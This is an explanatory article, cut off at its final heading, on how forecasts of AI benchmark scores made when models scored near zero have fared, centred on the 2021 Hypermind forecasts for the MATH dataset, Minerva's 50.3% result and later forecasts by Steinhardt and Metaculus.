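# Forecasts of AI benchmark progress made while models scored near zero, and how they fared

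## Near-zero scores and how forecasts about them are judged

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems, usually by the percentage of tasks a system solves. Several times since 2021, people have made numerical forecasts of how fast scores would rise on benchmarks where the best models still failed almost every task. Forecasters estimated future scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, when the best model scored 6.9%. Others bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, or made predictions about the ARC-AGI grid puzzles and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The target dates for many of these forecasts have now passed.

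A near-zero score here means a best score of a few percent or less, or no success at all. The 6.9% on MATH is at the upper edge of that range. Such scores are of interest partly because developers want to know that a dangerous ability is coming before any model has it, when models still score close to zero on tests of it.

### What a score near zero can mean

Low scores on a new benchmark are partly deliberate. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each candidate question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. GPT-4o still scored 2.7% on the finished exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1%. Models answer with some randomness, so a model that missed a question during screening may later answer it correctly by luck.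 About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so guessing on those alone could score almost 5% on the whole exam. Phan and colleagues warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, treat scores below 5% on their own puzzles as probable noise. Their results also show that near-zero scores can hide large differences between systems. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 53% on the older version of the puzzles, and Icecuber, an entry from a 2020 competition, scored 17%. On the newer version they scored 3.0% and 1.6%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 1.4, though neither system had changed.

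A mean pass rate alone does not reveal how success varies across tasks, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes. Suppose two models both average 2% on a benchmark of 100 problems. The first always solves the same two easy problems and no others, while the second has a 2% chance of solving each problem. This difference matters to a forecaster because, if both models get 50 independent attempts at each problem and there is some way to recognise a correct answer, the first still solves 2% of the problems while the second solves about 64%.

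A model that occasionally solves benchmark problems can still score zero. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each of 100 problems, it will score exactly zero in about nine runs out of ten. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling answers to a problem until one or two pass, then estimating the success rate from the number of attempts. In principle this can measure any rate above zero, but lower rates require more attempts.

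A model sometimes scores near zero because nobody has yet tried it with good tools and instructions. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, with a deliberately simple set of tools and instructions. It scored about 33%, while the best public setup known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Those scores are far from zero, but a similar gap can occur near zero when a test is new and few people have had time to experiment with it.

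The scoring formula can also produce a low number. On the interactive puzzles of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system's score on a level is based on the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, squared. A system that completes a level in 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 has a ratio of 0.1 and earns 1%. A later system could score much higher by completing the same levels in fewer actions.

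### Two low scores, several forecasts

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. The best model solves two of them in year 1 and four in year 2, so the score goes from 1% to 2%. A straight line through those scores rises one percentage point a year.

The alternative is to draw the line through log-odds. The log-odds of a score p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), the ratio of successes to failures. On this scale 1% is −4.60 and 2% is −3.89, a step of 0.70, which is about the same as the step from 33% to 50%. A constant yearly step in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when converted back to percentages, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

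| Year | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds | Log-odds line if the year-1 model had solved one question, not two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% | 25% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 58% |
| 6 | 6% | 25% | 85% |
| 7 | 7% | 41% | 96% |

The same two scores give a year-7 forecast of 7% or 41%, depending on the scale. The S-curve has the more sensible shape, since a score cannot pass 100%, and Pimpale and colleagues fit sigmoids for the same kind of task. But as the last column shows, one fewer lucky answer in year 1 moves the year-7 forecast from 41% to 96%. If the year-1 model had solved nothing, its log-odds would be minus infinity and there would be no line to draw. Switching to log-odds therefore does not make a forecast from two noisy points near the floor reliable, but it does suggest that the range of reasonable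 forecasts is very wide.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured what the missing trend costs. They worked with a family of models that differ mainly in the amount of computation spent on training, and tried to predict how the largest would do on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It scored 25.9%. An S-curve fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its training computation came out 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of it barely helped (12 points too low).

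To address this, they make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, so that even small models score above zero. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, so they fit one curve to compute and help together and use it to predict accuracy without help. This brought the GSM8K forecast to within 3 points of the actual score. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The task was easier than a public forecast, though, because they predicted the score of a larger model in the same family, while someone forecasting the best score two years ahead must also allow for methods not yet invented.

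### How people record a forecast

Some forecasts give a number with an interval around it. The number is usually the median, which the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. The interval is a credible interval, the range that the forecaster thinks has a stated probability, such as 90%, of containing the result. For example, one forecast on the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* has a median of 76.3% and a 50% credible interval from 70.7% to 79.5%.

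Other forecasts give the probability that an event happens by a date, such as a 10% chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025. This form suits contests and thresholds, but it discards information about near misses.

A prediction market's price is also a probability, set by trading. In a simple market, a share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the share costs 0.45, a trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain 0.15 by buying, and such purchases push the price up. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% at one point.

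Most of the forecasts come from the same few platforms and groups. Hypermind pays recruited forecasters according to their accuracy. Metaculus is a public forecasting site that scores its users and publishes a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Manifold runs prediction markets, mostly in play money. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on earlier questions. Subject experts, here mostly AI researchers, know the systems well but often have no such record.

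Every forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for determining whether the event has happened or which score counts. They may forbid a calculator, cap the money spent per task, exclude certain training data or require the result to be public by midnight on a given day. Many questions ask for the best published score, meaning the highest credible result anyone has reported by the date, so the answer depends partly on whether anyone runs the test and publishes the result. If a model reaches 45% unaided and 60% with a calculator, a forecast of 50% is too high if the rules forbid calculators and too low if they allow them.

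### How to judge a forecast

The natural measure for a numerical forecast with an interval is the percentile of the outcome, meaning the share of probability the forecaster placed below the actual result. The MATH result on the Metaculus page just mentioned was 69.6%, which is under the lower quartile of 70.7%. The outcome therefore fell below the 25th percentile, which is an unremarkable miss. If a forecaster's 90% interval ran from 8% to 30%, with equal probability left on either side, a score of 34% would be above the 95th percentile.

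The usual measure for forecasts of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The market at 45% would score 0.30 on a yes and 0.20 on a no. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

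The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so higher is better and zero is perfect. The 10% forecast scores −2.30 if the event happens and −0.11 if it does not. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and a forecaster who gave the event twice the probability a rival did scores one bit higher if it happens. Bits are therefore the natural unit for the stakes in the olympiad bet.

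The Brier score and the log score treat very small probabilities differently, and such probabilities are common in forecasts about tests that models fail. If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00) but clearly different log scores (−4.6 and −6.9). A forecast of exactly 0% gets a log score of minus infinity if the event happens. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends this penalty with the example of a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can't keep playing. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by limiting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

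Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a sincere belief. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show how a scoring rule can lack this property. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, a person who knows that the chance of a six is 17% would average 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%, so exaggerating would improve the score. Under the log score, the same person does better by saying 17%, averaging −0.45 rather than −0.54.

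A forecasting score is hard to interpret without some idea of how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of a forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Metaculus has reported a Brier score of 0.207 on AI questions and rejected the claim that this is close to a coin flip. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives a score of 0.127 for the site's community predictions across all subjects. The scores may differ because the people forecasting on AI questions were less accurate forecasters or because those questions were harder.

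### When a miss counts as a bias

Under-reading here means giving too little weight to an early success, so that progress turns out faster than forecast. Over-reading means giving it too much weight, so that progress turns out slower than forecast. If a score climbs from 1% to 4% and a forecaster expects 8% a year later, a result of 30% suggests under-reading. If the forecaster instead expects 30%, a result of 6% suggests over-reading.

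One result can only suggest that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. If a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things happen, one result in ten will still fall outside their 90% intervals. Over ten independent forecasts, the chance of at least one such miss is about 65%. Two results in a row above the 95th percentile are stronger evidence of poor calibration, since two independent, calibrated forecasts would both miss that way only once in 400 tries. But benchmarks are rarely independent. A new training method can raise scores on several of them in the same month, in which case two misses are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

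Forecasts on many questions can be tested for bias by checking the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are sound, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a cluster near the top means that forecasters tended to predict too low. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied this test to 69 resolved questions and found no bias overall. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers, and these errors roughly cancelled. The benchmarks included image tests on which systems already scored well above zero, so the finding does not establish whether forecasts are biased when scores are near zero.

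Four questions help assess each case. What was the best published score when the forecast was made, and had anyone tried hard to raise it? What exactly did people forecast, and how wide was their interval? What happened by the closing date? Under which rules did the result count?

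## The 2021 forecasts for the MATH dataset and the result of June 2022

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, with 5,000 set aside as a test. In one problem, a boy has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can pick. He can pick two yellow marbles, which gives one pair, or two marbles of different colours, which gives six pairs from the four colours, so the answer is 7.

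A model has to write its own answer, and a program compares it with the correct one, treating 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. Guessing therefore scores much lower than on a multiple-choice test, although a model that always answers with a small whole number will sometimes be right. For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

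The language models of the day scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was trained first on AMPS, a large collection of exercises that the same team had assembled, and then on MATH's own practice problems. It solved about 15% of the easiest problems and 4% of the hardest. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored only 5.2%, but it was tested much less thoroughly, because the team could not train it on AMPS and the eight examples it was given before each problem showed final answers without any working.

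### Why larger models looked like a dead end

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not be enough for substantial progress on MATH. Increasing the size of their GPT-2 models fifteenfold raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to about 10^35 parameters. They called this impractical and wrote that large gains would need new algorithms.

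The figure depends on the scale used for accuracy, as it did in the invented example of a score that goes from 1% to 2%. A straight line in log-odds through the same two accuracies reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters, sixteen orders of magnitude fewer. That is still tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3, so the conclusion about size holds on either scale.

Other experiments in the paper gave little reason for optimism. When the team showed a GPT-2 model all of a worked solution except the final answer, it still got only about 40% right. When they asked the best model to write out its own solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one early mistake led to others.

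### The contest on Hypermind

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind in August 2021. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The contest was open until the end of September.

Only MATH had a near-zero score. The other three benchmarks started much higher and are included for comparison. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and the best model already scored 49.8%. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often an image classifier is still right after an attacker has slightly altered the pictures to fool it.

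Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split across the four years, with more money for the later ones. Hypermind typically pays forecasters by a proper scoring rule, but splitting a fixed pool among them makes the incentive only approximately proper, because a forecaster who wants to finish ahead of the others may gain by exaggerating. A fixed pool also gives forecasters a reason to keep their arguments to themselves. Eli Lifland, who took part, complained that the question pages contained very little discussion.

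The crowd's forecasts for MATH were as follows. The last column gives the step from the previous row in log-odds.

| Date | MATH score | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (actual) | 6.9% | |
| June 2022 (forecast) | 12.7% | 0.67 |
| June 2023 (forecast) | 21% | 0.60 |
| June 2024 (forecast) | 31% | 0.52 |
| June 2025 (forecast) | 52% | 0.88 |

The forecast rises by more percentage points each year, but its log-odds rise fairly steadily, by around 0.67 a year, so the crowd in effect predicted an S-curve. It did not extrapolate the slow improvement with model size that the MATH paper had measured.

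Steinhardt thought the predicted progress was surprisingly fast. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time and said he would be impressed by a system that solved more than half of the problems. The crowd's trend was consistent with 80% by about 2028, which he said seemed "wild" to him, but he revised his own expectations upwards. Lifland was also sceptical and entered lower numbers than the crowd for 2025.

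### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The MATH score was almost four times the forecast. In log-odds, it rose by 2.61 in about a year, while the crowd had expected a rise of 2.68 over four years. Steinhardt (2022) described the progress as "much faster than predicted" in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics.

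Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the pace of AI development, reports that the crowd thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. If the crowd's distribution were a bell curve centred on 12.7%, with 5% of its probability above 20%, its standard deviation would be 4.4 points, and the actual result of 50.3% would be more than eight standard deviations above the centre. The real distribution may have had a different shape, so the implied probability should not be taken literally, but the miss was unusually large on any plausible reading of the forecast.

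Two misses out of four is also more than one would expect from calibrated forecasters. If the questions were independent, two or more results would fall outside calibrated forecasters' 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so the two misses are not independent.

Progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because resistance to attack is a safety property, while the other three benchmarks measure ability. A single result inside the 90% interval is weak evidence of a general difference between safety and ability, but it shows that the forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

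### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The team started with PaLM, a general language model that Google had already trained in three sizes, the largest with 540 billion parameters.

They then continued its training on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text from scientific papers and from web pages that contain formulas. Ordinary methods for cleaning web text often remove or mangle mathematical notation, so the team wrote a process that kept it intact. They describe this dataset as the main novelty of their work.

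In the test, the model saw four sample problems with worked solutions, then wrote out its reasoning for a new problem and finished with an answer. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. Only the final answer counted, so a correct answer earned full credit even if the reasoning was wrong. The model had no calculator or other tool.

Finally, the team had the largest model attempt each problem 64 times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer in more than 10%. One attempt will probably fail, but in 64 attempts the right answer appears about 19 times and the most common wrong answer about 6 times, so the vote nearly always picks the right one. Voting needs no answer key, but it fails on problems where the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right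 one.

Lewkowycz and colleagues report the scores on MATH for all three sizes, which makes it possible to separate most of these steps.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva (PaLM with mathematical training) | Minerva with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The mathematical training accounts for the largest share of the gain, raising the biggest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%. Voting added another 16.7 points. The table does not show how much written-out reasoning contributed, because the models generated worked solutions throughout. Voting also depends partly on that reasoning, since a model that reaches its answer by different routes has more chances to arrive at the right one.

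The PaLM column fits the MATH paper's pessimism rather well. Extending the GPT-2 trend of 1.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters to 540 billion gives about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The two sets of models were trained differently, so the close match is partly luck. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have been right that size alone would do little, though other improvements arrived sooner than they expected.

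Beating the forecast did not require a larger model. The smallest Minerva had about a twentieth of the parameters of GPT-3, which already existed when the contest opened. It scored 14.1% with a single attempt at each problem and 25.4% with a vote among multiple attempts, both above the crowd's forecast of 12.7%. Even a forecaster who knew in 2021 that models would not grow over the next year could have guessed far too low.

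### What forecasters could have known in September 2021

Google first described PaLM in 2022, after the contest had closed. But a large surprise did not require a model of PaLM's size, as the smallest Minerva showed, and GPT-3 had been available since 2020.

The MATH paper itself contained evidence that training on mathematical text helps. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, after training on AMPS, did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had not seen AMPS. The effect was large but easy to overlook, because both models scored around 5%. However, when the team added three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics website to the AMPS training of another GPT-2 model, its score slipped from 6.2% to 6.0%. Someone reading this in 2021 could reasonably have expected more mathematical text to help a little, or not at all. That would have been wrong for larger models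 trained on better data, but nobody had yet published a MATH score for such a model.

Hendrycks and colleagues had also published a test of having models write out their reasoning, which made their best model worse. They expected it to help once models made fewer mistakes in the intermediate steps, and it did. The paper that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, after the contest had closed.

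The idea of drawing many attempts and choosing among them had appeared by July 2021 in OpenAI's work on models that write code. The Minerva team cites a 2022 paper for the specific method of taking a majority vote over final answers. A well-informed forecaster might have guessed that a similar method would be used in mathematics, but would have had no measurement of how much it would raise scores.

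So the forecasters had two useful leads and one technique that seemed to make results worse. It would be unfair to expect them to have predicted Minerva.

 

The fair criticism is that their forecast was too narrow. The 6.9% came from the first paper on the benchmark, which tested only a few models in a few ways, and nobody else had yet seriously tried to raise it. The AI researcher Owain Evans made this point after the result came out. He thought that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he had the benefit of hindsight. He cited LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. One such case does not establish how often scores on new benchmarks jump, but forecasters could have found it in 2021.

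Lifland explains his own mistake similarly in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. He writes that he underestimated how many easy improvements remained and how many people would look for them after GPT-3 drew attention to language models. He also thinks he gave too little weight to how fast scores had risen on other new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, models passed the human score in about a year and a half.

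### Whether better forecasters would have come closer

The forecasts may have missed partly because the forecasters were weak. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 went to the 2022 round. If Hypermind had split that evenly over the contest's six questions (two concerned computing power) and the 60 to 70 people who answered each, each person would have received about $8 for the 2022 MATH forecast. Steinhardt later said that the forecasters did not seem very good at AI questions, or else were not trying hard enough.

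Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, and the limits varied from question to question. Lifland wrote at the time that all his forecasts would have had much longer tails if the site had allowed it. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), another participant recalled that a cap on width had badly constrained some predictions. The participant also recalled that the site displayed current scores next to the questions, and suspected that this led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores.

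The cap does not explain the miss on MATH, though, because Lifland did not use the full width the site allowed on the 2022 question. He said he would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus permits, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, where the miss was smaller, he gave a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

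The bell curve used earlier to approximate the crowd's forecast would need a standard deviation of about 23 points, up from 4.4, to put 50.3% at the 95th percentile without moving the middle. More than a quarter of its probability would then fall below zero, which is impossible for a test score, and the best published score could not even fall below the 6.9% already achieved. A sensible forecast with room for 50% would have been lopsided, with a steep left side and a long tail to the right. That shape is hard to express in an interface that offers only simple curves, but forecasters would also have had to think of it.

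Lifland's results are a useful check because he had a good record elsewhere. He was at the top of the overall leaderboard on INFER, another forecasting site, and ninth on Metaculus. In Hypermind's 2022 round he came 70th of 146, slightly better than average, despite missing badly on both MATH and MMLU. He called his MATH forecast quite poor. That he still ranked near the middle suggests that many other participants had made the same mistakes.

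Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Lifland was a member, so the group's forecast was not fully independent of his. The group used a tool that accepted distributions of any shape. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of their forecast of the best MATH score for 2026.

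Samotsvety did not forecast 2022, so their exact percentile for that year is unknown. But they gave a 25% chance to passing 50.3% by 2026, and because a best score cannot fall, their chance of passing it by June 2022 could be at most 25%. If they had spread that chance evenly over five years, the first year would have received about 5%, putting the result near their 95th percentile. They probably gave more of it to later years, when models would be better, which would put the result at an even higher percentile. Samotsvety also underestimated progress, but less severely than the crowd did.

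It is hard to blame Hypermind's crowd for the forecasting error, because the crowd was closer to the truth about the general pace of progress than the experts who might have been hired to correct it. Its forecasters thought a score of 52% about as likely as not by June 2025. Samotsvety, with better pay and better software, considered a similar score unlikely even in 2026. Lifland and Steinhardt were also more pessimistic than the crowd about the later years.

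Machine-learning researchers might have done better, but Planned Obsolescence looked for advance predictions from researchers other than Steinhardt and found none. Steinhardt believed that the typical researcher expected even slower progress than he did, partly because at least one person had called MATH a pointless dataset that was too far beyond what models could do. He later said this impression came from informal conversations, and people may well answer more carefully when they have to commit to a probability.

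### If the question had closed a day earlier

Minerva appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The timing matters a good deal in judging the forecasts, because they were predictions of the best score published by that date.

On 29 June, more than a year after the MATH paper, the best published score was apparently still 6.9%, which Lewkowycz and colleagues list as the previous record. Some other results are hard to compare with this score. In 2021 a group led by Iddo Drori used OpenAI's Codex to solve MATH problems by writing programs, which often called existing software to solve equations or take limits. The group also tested a language model without such programs, but on only 90 of the problems.

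The rules also raised the question of whether programs should count. In a discussion under *AI forecasting two years in*, a commenter who had helped to collect MATH's human scores said that the forecasting questions assumed no calculators. The commenter had spelled this out in early 2022 under Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, but the Hypermind contest had stopped taking its first forecasts by then. The reason given is a good one: a program can try a thousand possible answers to a competition problem, which tests something other than the ability to solve it.

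If the result had been 6.9%, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high. That would have been an unremarkable miss, since 6.9% is at about the 10th percentile of the bell curve used earlier. If the other three scores were already public by then, two of the contest's four results would have been above the forecast and two below it, and the forecasts would have shown no obvious lean towards pessimism.

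Yet models were already better at MATH than the published record indicated. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, the latest language model that OpenAI had made available to the public, it scored 19.1%. Anyone with access could have run that test in the preceding weeks. If someone had published that score on 29 June, the crowd's forecast would have been 6.4 points too low, with the result at about the 93rd percentile of the same bell curve. The apparent accuracy of the 2022 forecast therefore depended on who had run which test and when they announced the result, as well as on what models could do.

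A one-day change would not have made the rest of the forecast accurate. The crowd had originally predicted 21% for June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%. Even if no model had beaten Minerva's 50.3%, that prediction would have been far too low.

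## Forecasts for MATH after the 2022 jump

Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH in June 2022, so later forecasts did not start near zero and serve here only as comparison cases. They are useful because some of the same people forecast the benchmark again after seeing how badly the first round of forecasts had gone.

### Steinhardt and two crowds try again

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, with his reasoning, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). He and his research group had spent an hour on the forecast, using several approaches.

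One way to forecast the score was to extend the trend. The best score had risen by roughly 2.9 percentage points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would bring it to 85.1%. But progress on other language benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, so Steinhardt guessed that the MATH score would rise about 60% as fast as before, which gave an estimate of 71%.

The group also listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how much each might add. Steinhardt expected a gain of 21 points if a large company made a serious attempt, and this again gave about 71%.

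He then estimated the chance of no significant progress. By his count, six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is 18%. He put the chance of a year with no major paper on mathematical ability at 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but he raised his estimate to 12% because he thought the two would tend to happen in the same year, and that a lab might not test its new model on MATH.

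From this he arrived at a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus community was at 74%. His 80% interval ran from 55% to 90%. The 2021 crowd's 80% interval for June 2022 was only about 11 points wide, based on the bell curve used earlier to approximate its forecast.

| | MATH, June 2023 | Error in points | MMLU, June 2023 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt (median) | 73% | +3.4 | 82% | −4.4 |
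| Metaculus (median) | 74% | +4.4 | similar to Steinhardt's | |
| Hypermind (median) | 64.1% | −5.5 | 72.5% | −13.9 |
| Result | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters "again underestimated progress" in 2023, but the percentiles it cites do not support this for MATH, where both Steinhardt and Metaculus had expected a higher score than anyone achieved.

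So the forecasters had corrected themselves, at least on MATH and for one year, but they also had an easier question. A best score cannot fall, so the answer had to lie between 50.3% and 100%. Guessing the midpoint, 75.2%, would have missed by 5.5 points, as Hypermind did. In 2021 the midpoint would have been 53%, close to Minerva's eventual score, but nobody would have considered that a sensible forecast.

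Judgement did help, however, mainly through Steinhardt's guess that progress would slow but not stop. A forecaster who assumed no change would have been 19.3 points too low, and one who extended the straight line would have been 15.5 points too high. Extending a line through the log-odds would have been even less accurate, because the score had risen by 2.61 in log-odds over the previous year, and another such rise would have taken it to 93%. The actual rise was 0.82, not far from the 0.67 a year that Hypermind's crowd had predicted in 2021.

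The Metaculus crowd could keep revising its forecast during the year, but its revisions did not make it more accurate. Its median rose from 74% in July 2022 to 76.3% in the last forecast that Metaculus displays, which was slightly further from the actual result. Its upper quartile fell from 83% to 79.5% as the crowd became more confident. If anything, the crowd read slightly too much into the evidence.

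### Hypermind's miss on MMLU

Hypermind's forecast for MMLU is harder to excuse. The record in July 2022 was 67.5%, held by DeepMind's Chinchilla. But on the scientific and mathematical subjects, which make up 19 of the test's 57, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest adds (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%.

Steinhardt thought at the time that Hypermind's median of 72.5% was too low, because it was below what two existing models could already achieve between them. The crowd was in effect betting that nobody would match that combined performance in the next twelve months. Combining the models would have required Google or DeepMind, which were then separate organisations, to train a new one, and he gave that a 65% chance. According to a comment under his post, Flan-PaLM soon reached 75.2%. GPT-4 later set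 the final score of 86.4%, far outside Hypermind's distribution.

Hypermind's forecasts closed on 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt published his, so its forecasters had more time. But some may not have used it. One participant wondered whether the crowd's figure still included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated.

The same participant had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Published results lagged behind what models could do, as they had with davinci-002 on MATH in 2022.

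*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses this experiment to rank forecasters, with Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated and Hypermind underestimating by the widest margin. That ranking is fair for MMLU, but on MATH, Hypermind's median was only about one point further from the result than Metaculus's, and its range included the result. Two questions about language models over a single year are too few to rank forecasters.

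### Whether Steinhardt was right for the right reasons

Steinhardt had written down where he expected the gains to come from, so he could check that as well as the number, which a forecaster can get right by luck.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) reported the 69.6%, using GPT-4. The researchers had the model write solutions to MATH's practice problems, kept the ones that reached the correct answer, and trained the model on them once. They only meant to teach it to put each step on a new line, so that a program could tell the steps apart. Steinhardt suspects this training accidentally produced the largest single gain. Another group had used a similar technique to raise a model's score on GSM8K's school-level problems from 74% to 82%.

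The table compares the gains he had in mind in July 2022 with his estimates a year later, in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among answers than a majority vote | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
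| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| A larger model | about 2, if anyone did it | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

The figures in the second column are guesses, because nobody ran the experiments that would separate these effects and OpenAI had published very little about how it trained GPT-4. The estimates add up to 18 points, while the actual gain was 19.3.

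Still, the forecast was decent for an hour's work. Most of the sources of improvement on his list contributed about as much as he had thought they might. He forgot that a new model would probably have more training data as well as more parameters. He also forgot that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, GPT-4's additional mathematical training used 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

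He considered the improvement in the top row the most promising. When the 62-billion-parameter Minerva made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was correct, with sound reasoning, on at least 68% of problems. A majority vote picked the right answer on only about 43%. A method that always recognised the correct attempt would therefore have raised the score by 25 points without any improvement to the model.

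Lightman and colleagues built a better method of choosing answers, which added about 10 points, but it did not count because they had trained it on data that the question's rules excluded. Had it counted, the score would have been close to 80%, at about the 68th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. His forecast looks fine in either case, but whether it was too low or too high depends on a rule about training data. He also decided what counted in ambiguous cases, an arrangement he had called "perhaps a bit sketchy" when he made the forecast.

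### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

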